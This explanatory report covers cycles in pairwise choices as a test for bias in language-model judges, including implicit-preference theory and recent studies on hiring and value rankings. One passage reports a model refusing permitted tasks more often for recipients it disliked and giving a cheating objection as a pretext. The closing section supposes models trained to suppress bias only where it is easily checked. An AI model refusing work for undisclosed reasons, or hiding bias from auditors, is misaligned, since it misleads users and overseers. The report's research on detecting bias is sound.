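# Cycles in pairwise choices as a test for bias in language models

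## What is a cycle in pairwise choices?

A pairwise choice is a decision between two options. A recruiter who compares three candidates two at a time makes three pairwise choices. If the recruiter picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the choices form a cycle, because following them from winner to loser leads back to the first candidate. No ranking of the candidates fits all three choices, so something other than a ranking must have shaped at least one of them. Psychologists and economists have long studied such cycles in people. Researchers now look for them in language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, partly because people use these models to compare answers, applicants and patients, and partly because a cycle may reveal a bias that a direct question misses.

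Researchers ask about pairs because choosing between two options is easy. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, describe the method as popular in the social sciences for things that no instrument can measure, such as the seriousness of a crime. They developed a version to help choose treatments for cancer of the larynx. The drawback is that n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 options need 435 choices and 698 options need 243,253.

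### Judge models

A judge model is a language model that decides which of two texts, candidates or outcomes is better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this pairwise judging from pointwise judging, where the model gives each text a score, and listwise judging, where it orders a whole list.

Language models' pairwise choices are commonly used to rank other language models. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, gives many models the same instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with the answer of one fixed baseline model. Models are ranked by their win rate against the baseline. The benchmark never compares two ranked models directly, so the ranking relies on the assumption that a model that beats the baseline more often is better. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with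 20 models and found that the order changed when they changed the baseline.

Developers also use judge models to label training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model replaces human raters in picking the better of two answers, and the developer trains a new model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Any bias in the judge's picks can pass into the new model.

AI is also used to screen people. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications. These filters may well score applicants one by one, but researchers have tested pairwise comparisons for similar decisions. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues had three small open models decide, pair by pair, which homeless household in St. Louis should get housing first and which emergency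 patient a hospital should treat first. They used pairs because a model's ranking of a long list depends heavily on the list's length and order. Comparing every pair in the full datasets was impractical, so they sampled 40% of the pairs.

### What a consistent chooser looks like

Three properties of pairwise choices matter in this report. Completeness means that the chooser has an answer for every pair, so given Ana and Ben, the chooser prefers Ana, prefers Ben or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A recruiter with transitive preferences who would hire Ana before Ben, and Ben before Carla, would also hire Ana before Carla. Order invariance means that the answer stays the same when the two options swap places, so a judge model that picks Ana from "Ana or Ben" also picks Ana from "Ben or Ana".

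Most experiments impose completeness by asking for a winner and allowing no ties. A chooser that finds all three candidates equally good is coherent, but without the option of a tie it has to pick somehow, and its picks may well form a cycle. Allowing ties does not always help. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four judge models pairs of answers that followed the instructions equally well, and allowed them to reply "tie". The models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of the pairs, but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored the answers one at a time.

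Order invariance can fail without any cycle, and testing it takes only two options. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested this property, which it calls asymmetry, by asking five models about each pair in both orders. The models chose the same winner both times for between 67% and 83% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Those models are now old, but the check remains standard because if a model leans towards whichever option comes first, its choices give little information about the options.

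### Why no ranking produces a cycle

Suppose the three choices did follow a ranking. We could then give each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Choosing A over B requires A's number to be higher than B's, and choosing B over C requires B's to be higher than C's, so A's must also be higher than C's. But choosing C over A requires C's number to be higher than A's, so no ranking is consistent with all three choices.

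*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives an example from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model. The model had to choose which of two people to sacrifice in dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a runaway car should spare. Over repeated trials that varied the wording and the order of the options, it tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, so they don't show whom the model protects most.

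Cycles can run through more than three options, but when every pair has been compared, checking triples is enough to find out whether a ranking exists. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If it also chooses C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it chooses A over C, then A, C and D do. By the same argument, any longer cycle contains a cyclic triple. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) notes that a full set of pairwise choices therefore fits a ranking if and only if it contains no cyclic triple. This test can fail when comparisons are missing. If the experimenter never asked about A and C or about B and D, the choices contain a cycle of four but no cyclic triple.

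### How often chance produces a cycle

Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patterns of choice.

| A or B? | B or C? | A or C? | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | A, B, C |
| A | B | C | none (cycle) |
| A | C | A | A, C, B |
| A | C | C | C, A, B |
| B | B | A | B, A, C |
| B | B | C | B, C, A |
| B | C | A | none (cycle) |
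| B | C | C | C, B, A |

Of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choices among three options, six match the six possible rankings and two are cycles. Someone who settles each pair by tossing a fair coin produces every pattern equally often, so their choices form a cycle 25% of the time. With ten options there are 120 triples, and coin tosses will make about 30 of them cyclic.

A cycle rate means little until it is compared with this figure, but the right baseline depends on which triples a test counts. Some tests count only triples in which the first two answers form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because transitivity determines the third answer only in those cases. Two of the four rows in the table that meet this condition are cycles, so the coin-flipper's rate on such a test is 50%. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of judgements on long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7%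 for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all well below both baselines.

The baseline is also close to the maximum possible for a large set. When there are more than three options, the triples share pairs, so they cannot all be cyclic at once. In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith derived a formula for the maximum. At most half of the triples can be cyclic with five options and about 28% with 30 options, and the limit falls towards 25% as the set grows. A judge model that reaches 25% on hundreds of applicants is therefore about as inconsistent as possible.

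### The Bradley–Terry model

People who rank the same options twice seldom give exactly the same answers, and language models often vary in the same way. A realistic account of choice therefore needs room for chance as well as a ranking. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a single score s and makes the odds of choosing it depend only on the difference between the two scores:

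P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If w stands for e^s, which is always positive, the formula becomes simpler:

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Suppose A, B and C have weights w of 4, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 4/6, or 67%, B beats C with probability 2/3, also 67%, and A beats C with probability 4/5, or 80%. Asking about each pair many times and taking the majority will recover the ranking. But if asked only once per pair, this chooser will sometimes produce a cycle. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or about 9%. The reverse cycle has exactly the same chance, 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5, so the total chance of a cycle is about 18%. If the three weights were equal, every choice would be a coin flip and the rate would return to 25%.

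The two directions of the cycle are equally likely for any scores, because both probabilities have the same numerator, the product of the three weights, and the same denominator. If each choice is independent of the others, a chooser who cycles in one direction much more often than the other does not fit the model.

Analysts more often use the model in reverse, collecting choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. Language model leaderboards use this procedure, as does much of the training based on human or AI preferences. Because the procedure gives each option a single score, the scores it returns cannot represent cycles, even when the choices contain many.

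### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic influence on choices from a feature that should not count in the task. A judge model that errs at random is unreliable but not biased, because its errors are not systematic. Whether a feature should count depends on the task. For example, length should count when the judge is asked which answer is more concise, but not when it is asked which is correct.

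Much of the research on judge models concerns biases from presentation, meaning the position, length, format or tone of the options. Tripathi and colleagues measured one such bias directly by rewriting the answer that a judge model had rejected from each pair. They made it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise choices, compared with 9% when it scored each answer separately. Small differences in style seem to matter more when the judge compares answers side by side.

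Researchers test for a different kind of bias, bias towards groups of people, with a method borrowed from studies of human employers. They send out applications that differ only in the applicant's identity. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit that used 24,024 pairs of fictitious Black and White candidates who differ only in name. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. All five models gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%.

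The two kinds can overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the judge models they tested favoured an answer in English over one in another language. Language is a feature of the text, but such a bias disadvantages people who write in other languages. Bias is harder to identify in the résumés used by Keita and colleagues. The male and female versions differed in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager" as well as in names and pronouns, and the descriptions accounted for a good part of the salary gap. An employer might argue that a technical lead deserves more. Whether that part of the gap is bias depends on what the job requires, which cannot be determined by analysing the choices.

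None of these studies needed a cycle to find a bias. A judge model that always ranked men above women, and ranked by merit within each group, would be grossly biased, but its choices would be transitive and so contain no cycles. Pokharel and colleagues state that their measures of consistency cannot detect such a judge.

### What a cycle leaves open

A cycle proves that something besides a single ranking shaped the choices, but it does not show what that was. Chance is the simplest candidate, as the Bradley–Terry example shows, and a chance cycle is most likely when the options are nearly equal.

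A cycle can also come from a conflict between several sound criteria. Suppose a judge model compares job candidates and picks whichever is better on at least two of three criteria. On experience the order is A, B, C; on education it is B, C, A; on references it is C, A, B. Then A beats B on experience and references, B beats C on experience and education, and C beats A on education and references. The result is a cycle, even though every criterion is transitive and relevant to the job. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century. Chawla and colleagues propose a variant for language models, in which each answer comes from one of several internally consistent orderings and the cycle appears only in the combined answers.

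A cycle can also arise when the weight of a factor changes from pair to pair. For example, a judge model might pick the more polished application unless the candidates' experience differs by two years or more, in which case it picks the more experienced candidate. Suppose A has four years of experience and the most polished application, B has five years and a less polished one, and C has six years and the least polished. The model will pick A over B and B over C on polish, then C over A on experience, every time. If the model used the candidates' sex instead of polish, the cycle would be a sign of bias. Economists call it an implicit preference when an attribute gains influence because the options also differ in other ways.

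The record of choices is the same in all three cases, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. A researcher has to find out which case produced a cycle before using it as evidence of bias.

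## How does an inconsistency differ from a preference?

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a judge model favours women. The employer can ask the model directly, and its answer is its stated preference. The employer can also have it choose between many pairs of candidates and look for a ranking that fits all the choices. Such a ranking is the model's revealed preference. If no ranking fits, the choices are inconsistent, and the model has no revealed preference over the whole set of candidates.

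A stated preference can conflict with a revealed one even when the choices are consistent. For example, a model might always pick women but answer "no" when asked whether it favours them. The table shows four cases an employer might meet.

| Case | Does the model admit that sex matters? | How it chooses between candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent and admitted | Yes | Picks the woman from every equally qualified pair |
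| Consistent and denied | No | Picks the woman from every equally qualified pair |
| Patterned contradiction | No | Picks the woman if both candidates hold the same degree, and the man if their degrees differ |
| Random contradiction | No | Picks Ana over Ben, Ben over Carla and Carla over Ana, then picks different winners when asked again |

The patterned contradiction forms a cycle of four choices. The employer chooses a man with a PhD over a woman with an MBA, the woman with the MBA over a man with an MBA, the man with the MBA over a woman with a PhD, and the woman with the PhD over the man with the PhD. The cycle recurs every time the employer repeats the questions. Economists call it a figure-8 cycle and take it as evidence of an implicit preference, in this case for men.

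A revealed preference describes choices without explaining them. A model might pick a candidate because it puts more weight on loyalty than on skill, or because it expects her to stay longer. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues try to separate what a model expects from what it values. They ask the model how likely the possible outcomes are and what it would decide, then work out how bad it would have to consider each outcome for its decisions to make sense.

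### A biased model can be perfectly consistent

A model that always ranks men above women produces no cycles. The same is true of a model with a subtler bias, which ranks candidates by merit but breaks ties between a man and a woman in the woman's favor. This is the same as adding a tiny bonus to women's merit scores, so the model's choices still follow a ranking.

On a test that only counts cycles, an impartial model can score worse than a biased one. Suppose two men and a woman are equally qualified. A model with no preference that picks at random will produce a cycle 25% of the time. A biased model that picks the woman over both men will never produce one, because each candidate in a cycle of three wins once and loses once, and the woman wins twice.

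Matched applications can expose such a bias. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that looked only at the content would pick the same CV both times, choosing the woman once and the man once. Across 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women.

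At 56.9%, the models were far from always picking the woman. Only pairs of CVs in which the same sex won both times can move the share away from 50%, so the woman must have won both times in about 14 percentage points more of the pairs than the man did. Position had a larger effect than sex, since the models picked whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time. But the names seem to have caused the gender gap, because it vanished when Rozado replaced them with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men and women equally often.

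The Bradley–Terry model can represent a bias like this. If a man and a woman are otherwise evenly matched, multiplying the woman's weight by 1.32 gives her a 56.9% chance of winning. Every candidate still has a single score, so any cycles would come from chance. Rozado compared only pairs, which was enough to detect the bias but does not show whether the models' choices were transitive.

The gap almost disappeared when the models scored each CV on its own, from 1 to 10. CVs with women's names scored slightly higher on average, but the effect size was a negligible 0.09, and no single model showed a significant difference. This may be because similar CVs often get the same score, whereas a forced choice turns even a slight leaning into a win. Similarly, Tripathi and colleagues found that judge models usually gave equally good answers the same score but seldom called them a tie. Rozado deliberately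 matched the CVs closely, so the study does not show whether a woman's name would outweigh a real difference in qualifications.

### What models answer and what they decide

Rozado did not ask the models whether they favoured women. Other researchers have compared models' answers about social groups with their decisions, and the early results suggested that the two often differ.

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with standard tests of bias, on which GPT-4 did well. It recognised 98% of the time when a question did not contain enough information to answer it. The researchers then asked eight models from 2023 and 2024 to make decisions about two people. For one decision, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and had to suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which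 a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Across the eight models, the decisions showed significant bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. The researchers used decisions about two people because psychologists have found that implicit bias shows more clearly when someone compares candidates than when they assess each one alone.

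Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared how much language models' answers and decisions differ between groups. They measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first described a decision, such as leaving home before a flood, and asked GPT-4o which group the person most likely belonged to. The average gap over 12 cases was 0.083, all of it from one case in which GPT-4o always answered "politically liberal". They then had GPT-4o invent characters from each group and make the decision as each character. The average gap rose to 0.549. For example, 99 of 100 Asian characters followed official advice not to join a protest, but none of the Black or Native American characters did. GPT-3, a much older model, had shown the reverse pattern, with a gap of 0.808 in its answers and 0.069 in its decisions.

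These results are about stereotypes more than preferences, because GPT-4o was predicting how people would behave, not choosing between them. The instructions also asked it to describe how likely each character was to act in a certain way, which encourages stereotyping. Without those descriptions, the gender and race gaps in the flood scenario disappeared.

Another weakness of both studies is that the direct questions allowed a model to answer that it did not know, but the decisions offered only two options, apart from refusing. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the available answers matter. It had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and compared the resulting ranking with the one implied by the models' choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the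 two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the value comparisons and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. But when the models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and for many models the correlation fell to around zero or below.

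An apparent conflict between stated and revealed preferences can therefore come from how the researcher asks the question. A forced choice can produce a ranking even when the model has no firm preference. This concern applies to Rozado's study too, because the models had to pick one of two very similar CVs.

*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by allowing "unknown" as an answer throughout and changing only how the question identifies people. A question might describe an old man and a younger one, or give Person A wrinkles and Person B smooth skin. The model must say which of them has trouble remembering things. If the text does not settle this, the right answer is "unknown". The bias score would be 1 for a model that always gave the stereotypical answer, and 0 for one that always answered "unknown" or whose guesses balanced out.

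The eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had an average bias score of 0.05 when the question named the group and 0.31 when it only hinted at the group. The three closed models, all small versions of commercial systems, scored fairly close to zero on both kinds of question. Claude 4.5 Haiku rose from 0.02 when the group was named to 0.10 when it was hinted at, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 0.06 to 0.03 and GPT-5-mini from 0.12 to 0.09. So not all language models show the gap that Bai and colleagues and Li and colleagues found.

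A model can have a low bias score and still answer badly. With indirect cues, GPT-5-mini answered "unknown" only 42% of the time, although that was always the right answer. Its guesses largely cancelled out, so it was unreliable rather than strongly biased. The averages also hide differences between groups. On caste, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

Bias can also appear without a comparison. In a November 2026 study, Keita and colleagues had models assess résumés one at a time and found higher salary estimates for men, whereas Rozado's models favoured women. Part of the difference came from the wording of the résumés, so they ran another experiment using the same descriptions in the male and female versions of 300 résumés. When the models played an ordinary recruiter, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models, by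 1.2% to 1.5%. When the models played a senior expert, this happened in only one of the four.

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. A difference of 1% or 2% is noticeable in a dollar amount but would hardly change a score out of ten. A salary estimate may also reflect a prediction of what employers will pay, and employers often pay women less. Neither study shows that language models favour one sex in general.

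### Does a consistent pattern deserve the name preference?

Economists call a ranking someone's revealed preference if it fits their choices, whatever produced those choices. In everyday use the word "preference" means more, since someone who prefers tea to coffee will order tea, recommend it and perhaps walk a little further to get it. If a model has preferences in this everyday sense, they should carry over from one task to another.

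The leaning towards women only partly carries over to a second study. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for outcomes that were good or bad for the person chosen. For good outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. If they favoured women in general, they should have picked the man about as often for bad outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, but they picked him only 51.3% of the time. This looks more like a tendency tied to certain kinds of question than a general preference for women to do better.

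A study from the UK government's AI Security Institute gives the best evidence that some preferences carry over from one way of asking to another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, so here the stated and revealed preferences agreed. That is less surprising than it would be in hiring, because both questions were openly about preferences and the models had little reason to hide them.

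The rankings also predicted the models' advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, all five models tended to recommend the one they preferred, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice when the recipients ranked low. But the rankings were much weaker predictors of how well the models performed tasks. In a reading test, the researchers told the models that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. For the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On harder tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, although they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

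Some refusals in the reading test suggest a preference that the model did not state. One model refused more often when the money would go to a recipient it ranked low, and in those cases it was more likely to object that answering would be cheating. If cheating were the real objection, it would apply equally to every recipient. Even so, Slama and colleagues think the rankings probably reflect associations learned from training data, not goals that the models pursue.

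In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) reported a more direct test of whether models work harder for what they prefer. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries, and fitted a ranking to the choices using a method from Mazeika and colleagues' study of whether models have coherent values. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing and passed checks for transitivity. They were also plainly biased. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

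The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of judge models compared the entries without seeing this promise. Excluding ties, entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The writing did not improve even when the promised outcome was saving 1,000 lives.

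The models did not do their best by default. When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without that encouragement. The models also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. These findings count against the objection that the models may have preferences but are trained to do every task well whatever the result, just as a surgeon may like one patient more than another and still operate on both with equal care. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings do not work as desires, at least in the tasks they tested.

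Results from economic games also suggest that preferences measured in one task may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those estimates to predict the final round of each game, where a player no longer has to think ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the money the model itself received.

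A model that consistently ranks female job applicants above equally qualified men disadvantages the men, whether or not it has desires or would work any harder for a woman. The thin sense of preference is enough to identify that bias, but it does not justify a prediction about a different task. An employer could not take a model's ranking of lives in different countries as evidence of how it would rank job applicants from those countries, and would have to test the model's hiring decisions directly.

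## How can a cycle reveal a hidden preference?

A chooser's hidden preference may show only in some comparisons. Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) formalized this idea in *Implicit Preferences*. Their main example is the figure-8 cycle described earlier, in which a hiring manager picks the woman when both candidates hold the same degree and the man when their degrees differ.

| Comparison | Winner | What differs |
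|---|---|---|
| Female MBA or male MBA | Female MBA | Gender |
| Male MBA or female PhD | Male MBA | Gender and degree |
| Female PhD or male PhD | Female PhD | Gender |
| Male PhD or female MBA | Male PhD | Gender and degree |

If we put the candidates at the corners of a square, with the women above the men and the MBAs to the left of the PhDs, the path from winner to loser traces a figure 8.

A preference for one degree cannot explain why both men won, because one had an MBA and the other a PhD. The manager seems to favor the woman when gender is the only difference between the candidates, but the man when their degrees also differ. Cunningham and de Quidt describe this manager as having an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men. "Implicit" refers only to the pattern of choices, so the manager may be fully aware of the preference.

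### Explicit value and implicit preference

The theory gives each candidate a number, called a utility, that can change with the rival:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σ xᵢ κᵢ θᵢ(x, z)

Here x is the candidate and z is the rival. The manager picks x if u(x, z) is higher than u(z, x). The explicit value v(x) stays the same whoever the rival is. The sum runs over the candidate's attributes, such as gender and degree, and each attribute i has three terms:

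- xᵢ records which version the candidate has, for example 1 for a man and −1 for a woman.
- κᵢ (kappa) is the direction of the implicit preference. For gender, it is 1 if the preference favours men, −1 if it favours women and 0 if there is none.
- θᵢ (theta) is the influence of that preference in this particular comparison.

If every κ is 0, the choices depend only on the explicit value, so they follow a ranking, even if the manager values a PhD in a man but not in a woman.

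Suppose the explicit value is 1 for women and −1 for men, regardless of degree. The manager also has an implicit preference for men, with an influence of 0.5 when only gender differs and 2 when the degrees differ too.

| Comparison | Woman's utility | Man's utility | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | Woman |
| Different degrees | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 + 2 = 1 | Man |

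These two results produce all four choices in the cycle.

The cycle would disappear if the manager cared enough about degrees. If a PhD added 3 points to a candidate's explicit value, the female PhD would have a utility of 2 against the male MBA's 1. The manager would then always choose a PhD over an MBA, and the choices would fit the ranking female PhD, male PhD, female MBA, male MBA. The implicit preference for men would be as strong as before, but no cycle would reveal it. Cunningham and de Quidt therefore advise using options that the chooser finds about equally good. For example, a manager who would always take a PhD over a bachelor's degree might hesitate if the less educated candidate also had work experience.

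### Why the cycle points to men

The theory requires two assumptions about influence to infer the direction of the preference. One is equivalence, which means that influence depends only on which attributes the candidates share. Gender must therefore have the same influence in the choice between a male MBA and a female PhD as in that between a male PhD and a female MBA.

Dilution means that an implicit preference gains influence, or at least loses none, when the candidates also differ in other ways. Cunningham and de Quidt give the example of a woman with a Harvard PhD who is compared with different men. An implicit gender preference has the least influence when the man also has a Harvard PhD, more when he has a Harvard MBA, and more again when he has a Yale MBA. Dilution does not determine whether the preference has more influence when he has a Harvard MBA or a Yale PhD, because the first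 differs from her qualification in degree and the second in university.

The inference itself takes a little algebra. Let a be the influence of the gender preference when only gender differs, and b its influence when the degrees differ too. In each of the four choices, the winner's utility exceeds the loser's, so the four margins must add up to more than zero. Every candidate wins once and loses once, so the explicit values cancel. Men win once with each degree, so any implicit preference about degrees cancels as well. Each win for a woman contributes −2κa, and each win for a man contributes 2κb. What remains is:

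4κ(b − a) > 0

Dilution implies that b is at least as large as a, so κ must be positive, which means an implicit preference for men. In the worked example, the margins 1, 2, 1 and 2 add up to 6, which equals 4 × (2 − 0.5).

### Which choices fit the theory

Cunningham and de Quidt's main result, a representation theorem, extends this reasoning to any set of choices. A researcher first guesses the direction of every implicit preference, for example that the manager implicitly favours women and has no implicit preference about degrees. The guess fits the choices unless some cycle, or combination of cycles, contradicts it. This happens when, for every attribute in the guess, the researcher can pair each win for the favoured side with a loss in which the preference had at least as much influence. Such pairs contradict the guess because an implicit preference should help the favoured side most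 where its influence is greatest.

In the manager's cycle, women win when gender has little influence and lose when it has more. This contradicts any guess that includes an implicit preference for women. A guess that involves only degrees also fails, because candidates with PhDs win one of the mixed comparisons and lose the other, even though degrees have the same influence in both. All the remaining guesses include an implicit preference for men.

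The proof treats each choice as an inequality, as in the sum above. Motzkin's transposition theorem implies that suitable explicit values and influences exist unless some weighted sum of the inequalities reduces to the impossible statement that zero is greater than zero. The theorem also covers ordinary rankings. If the guess is that there are no implicit preferences, any cycle contradicts it.

### What other cycles show

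Not every cycle identifies a single preference, and some contradict the theory's assumptions.

| Pattern | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right triangle | Female MBA over female PhD, female PhD over male PhD, male PhD over female MBA | An implicit preference for men, for PhDs or for both |
| Figure 8 | The manager's four choices | An implicit preference for men |
| Parallel right triangles | The triangle above, plus female PhD over male PhD, male PhD over male MBA, male MBA over female PhD | An implicit preference for men |
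| Square | Female MBA over female PhD, female PhD over male PhD, male PhD over male MBA, male MBA over female MBA | No implicit preference can explain the choices |

In the right triangle, the man loses when only gender differs but wins when the degrees differ too. The candidate with the PhD also loses when only the degree differs but wins when gender differs too. An implicit preference for men or for PhDs would explain the cycle equally well.

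A parallel triangle can show which implicit preference explains the cycle. The extra triangle in the table shows that the manager implicitly favours men or MBAs. The manager cannot implicitly favour both PhDs and MBAs, so only an implicit preference for men explains both triangles. This method is useful when a dataset lacks one of the choices needed for a figure 8, as did some of the human data that Cunningham and de Quidt reanalysed.

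In a square, the candidates in each pair differ in just one way, so no preference is diluted. The woman wins when both candidates have PhDs and loses when both have MBAs. Under equivalence, gender has the same influence in both comparisons, so its effects cancel, as do the effects of the degrees. The margins around the square would then have to add up to zero, which is impossible because each one is positive. A square that keeps recurring would therefore show that the assumptions are wrong for that chooser, though an occasional one could just be an error.

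A researcher can identify a gender preference without showing the chooser two candidates who differ only in gender. Suppose a manager compares women from Harvard with men from Yale, and picks the woman if their degrees match and the man if they do not. This figure 8 reveals an implicit preference for men or for Yale. If the manager does the same with women from Yale and men from Harvard, the preference must be for men or for Harvard, and only a preference for men explains both results. This method could help test a language model that recognises the usual comparison of two applications identical except for gender, provided its suppression of bias weakens gradually as the candidates become more different.

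The theory also applies to scores or salaries if the chooser sets them for two candidates side by side. It predicts that a manager who implicitly favours men will offer a man less when he appears beside a woman with the same degree than when her degree is different. In *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice*, which presents an earlier version of the theory, Cunningham and de Quidt (2016) point out that ratings can detect weaker preferences than choices can, because a small preference may change a rating without changing the winner. But a person can rate two candidates without really comparing them. A single change in a rating can also have several explanations, so the researcher again needs a matching pair of changes to isolate gender.

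### Three explanations for the manager's choices

The manager may be following a rule that applies only when all else is equal. The Norwegian School of Economics, for instance, states in its job advertisements that women will get preference if the candidates' qualifications are equivalent. A manager who prefers men but has to follow this rule will pick the woman when the degrees match, but can pick the man when they differ.

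Concern for appearances can produce the same choices. Picking a man over an otherwise identical woman reveals a lot about the manager's view of women, but if their degrees also differ, the degree might be the reason. Cunningham and de Quidt model an observer who learns about the manager's preferences from each choice. If the observer is equally unsure how the manager values gender and degrees, a difference in degree makes the choice about 29% less informative about gender under their assumptions. The manager is therefore less likely to look biased for picking the man. The observer can be the manager's own future self, since people also like to think of themselves as fair.

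The last possibility is an unconscious association. The manager has a good feeling about the male candidate and believes gender should not count, but doesn't know where the feeling comes from. If the degrees match, gender is the only possible source, so the manager can discount the feeling and choose the woman because of a slight explicit preference for women. If the degrees differ, the feeling might be a response to the man's degree, so the manager discounts only part of it and chooses the man.

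The four choices cannot show which explanation is right, but Cunningham and de Quidt suggest other tests in their 2016 paper. Someone who cares about appearances should favour men more when nobody is watching, while privacy should make no difference to an unconscious association. Earlier choices should also affect later ones. A direct choice between a man and an identical woman would alert a manager to an unconscious association, so later choices should show less of it. A manager following a rule would instead have to stay consistent with earlier choices. After picking the male PhD over the female MBA, the manager cannot pick the male MBA over the male PhD, because together those choices would put the male MBA above the female MBA.

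Offering three candidates at once can also help. Suppose a manager must choose between a female MBA, a male MBA and a male PhD. A manager who strongly prefers men but is not allowed to pick a man over a similar woman will take the male PhD. If a female PhD replaces the female MBA, the same manager will switch to the male MBA. In Cunningham and de Quidt's model of unconscious association, the manager would not switch, because both sets of candidates are equally informative about the manager's feelings.

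### Which explanation could fit a language model?

No published study appears to have used the figure-8 test on a language model, so any answer is an inference from other evidence. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) groups evidence of implicit bias into word associations, generated text and decisions. A cycle test would belong with the decisions, but the existing decision tests work differently. For example, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) calculated how often models gave the less desirable task to the marginalised group across 33,600 prompts. This average can detect a stereotype, but it doesn't show whether a model would reverse its choice if the people were more or less alike.

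The simplest of the three explanations for a model trained to avoid visible discrimination is that it learned a version of the all-else-equal rule. Developers can easily check pairs of applications that differ only in a name. If training corrected the model mainly on such pairs, it might learn to favour women in those pairs and keep an older preference for men elsewhere, without anyone writing the rule down.

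A model could also act out of concern for appearances without caring about its reputation. If human raters penalise answers that look biased, an unfair choice between very different candidates will draw fewer penalties than one between identical candidates. Training could then lead the model to behave like a manager who worries about what people think. A researcher could distinguish this from a rule by adding differences between the candidates one at a time. A rule should stop working as soon as the candidates differ in a way it does not cover, whereas the effect of concern for appearances should fade gradually.

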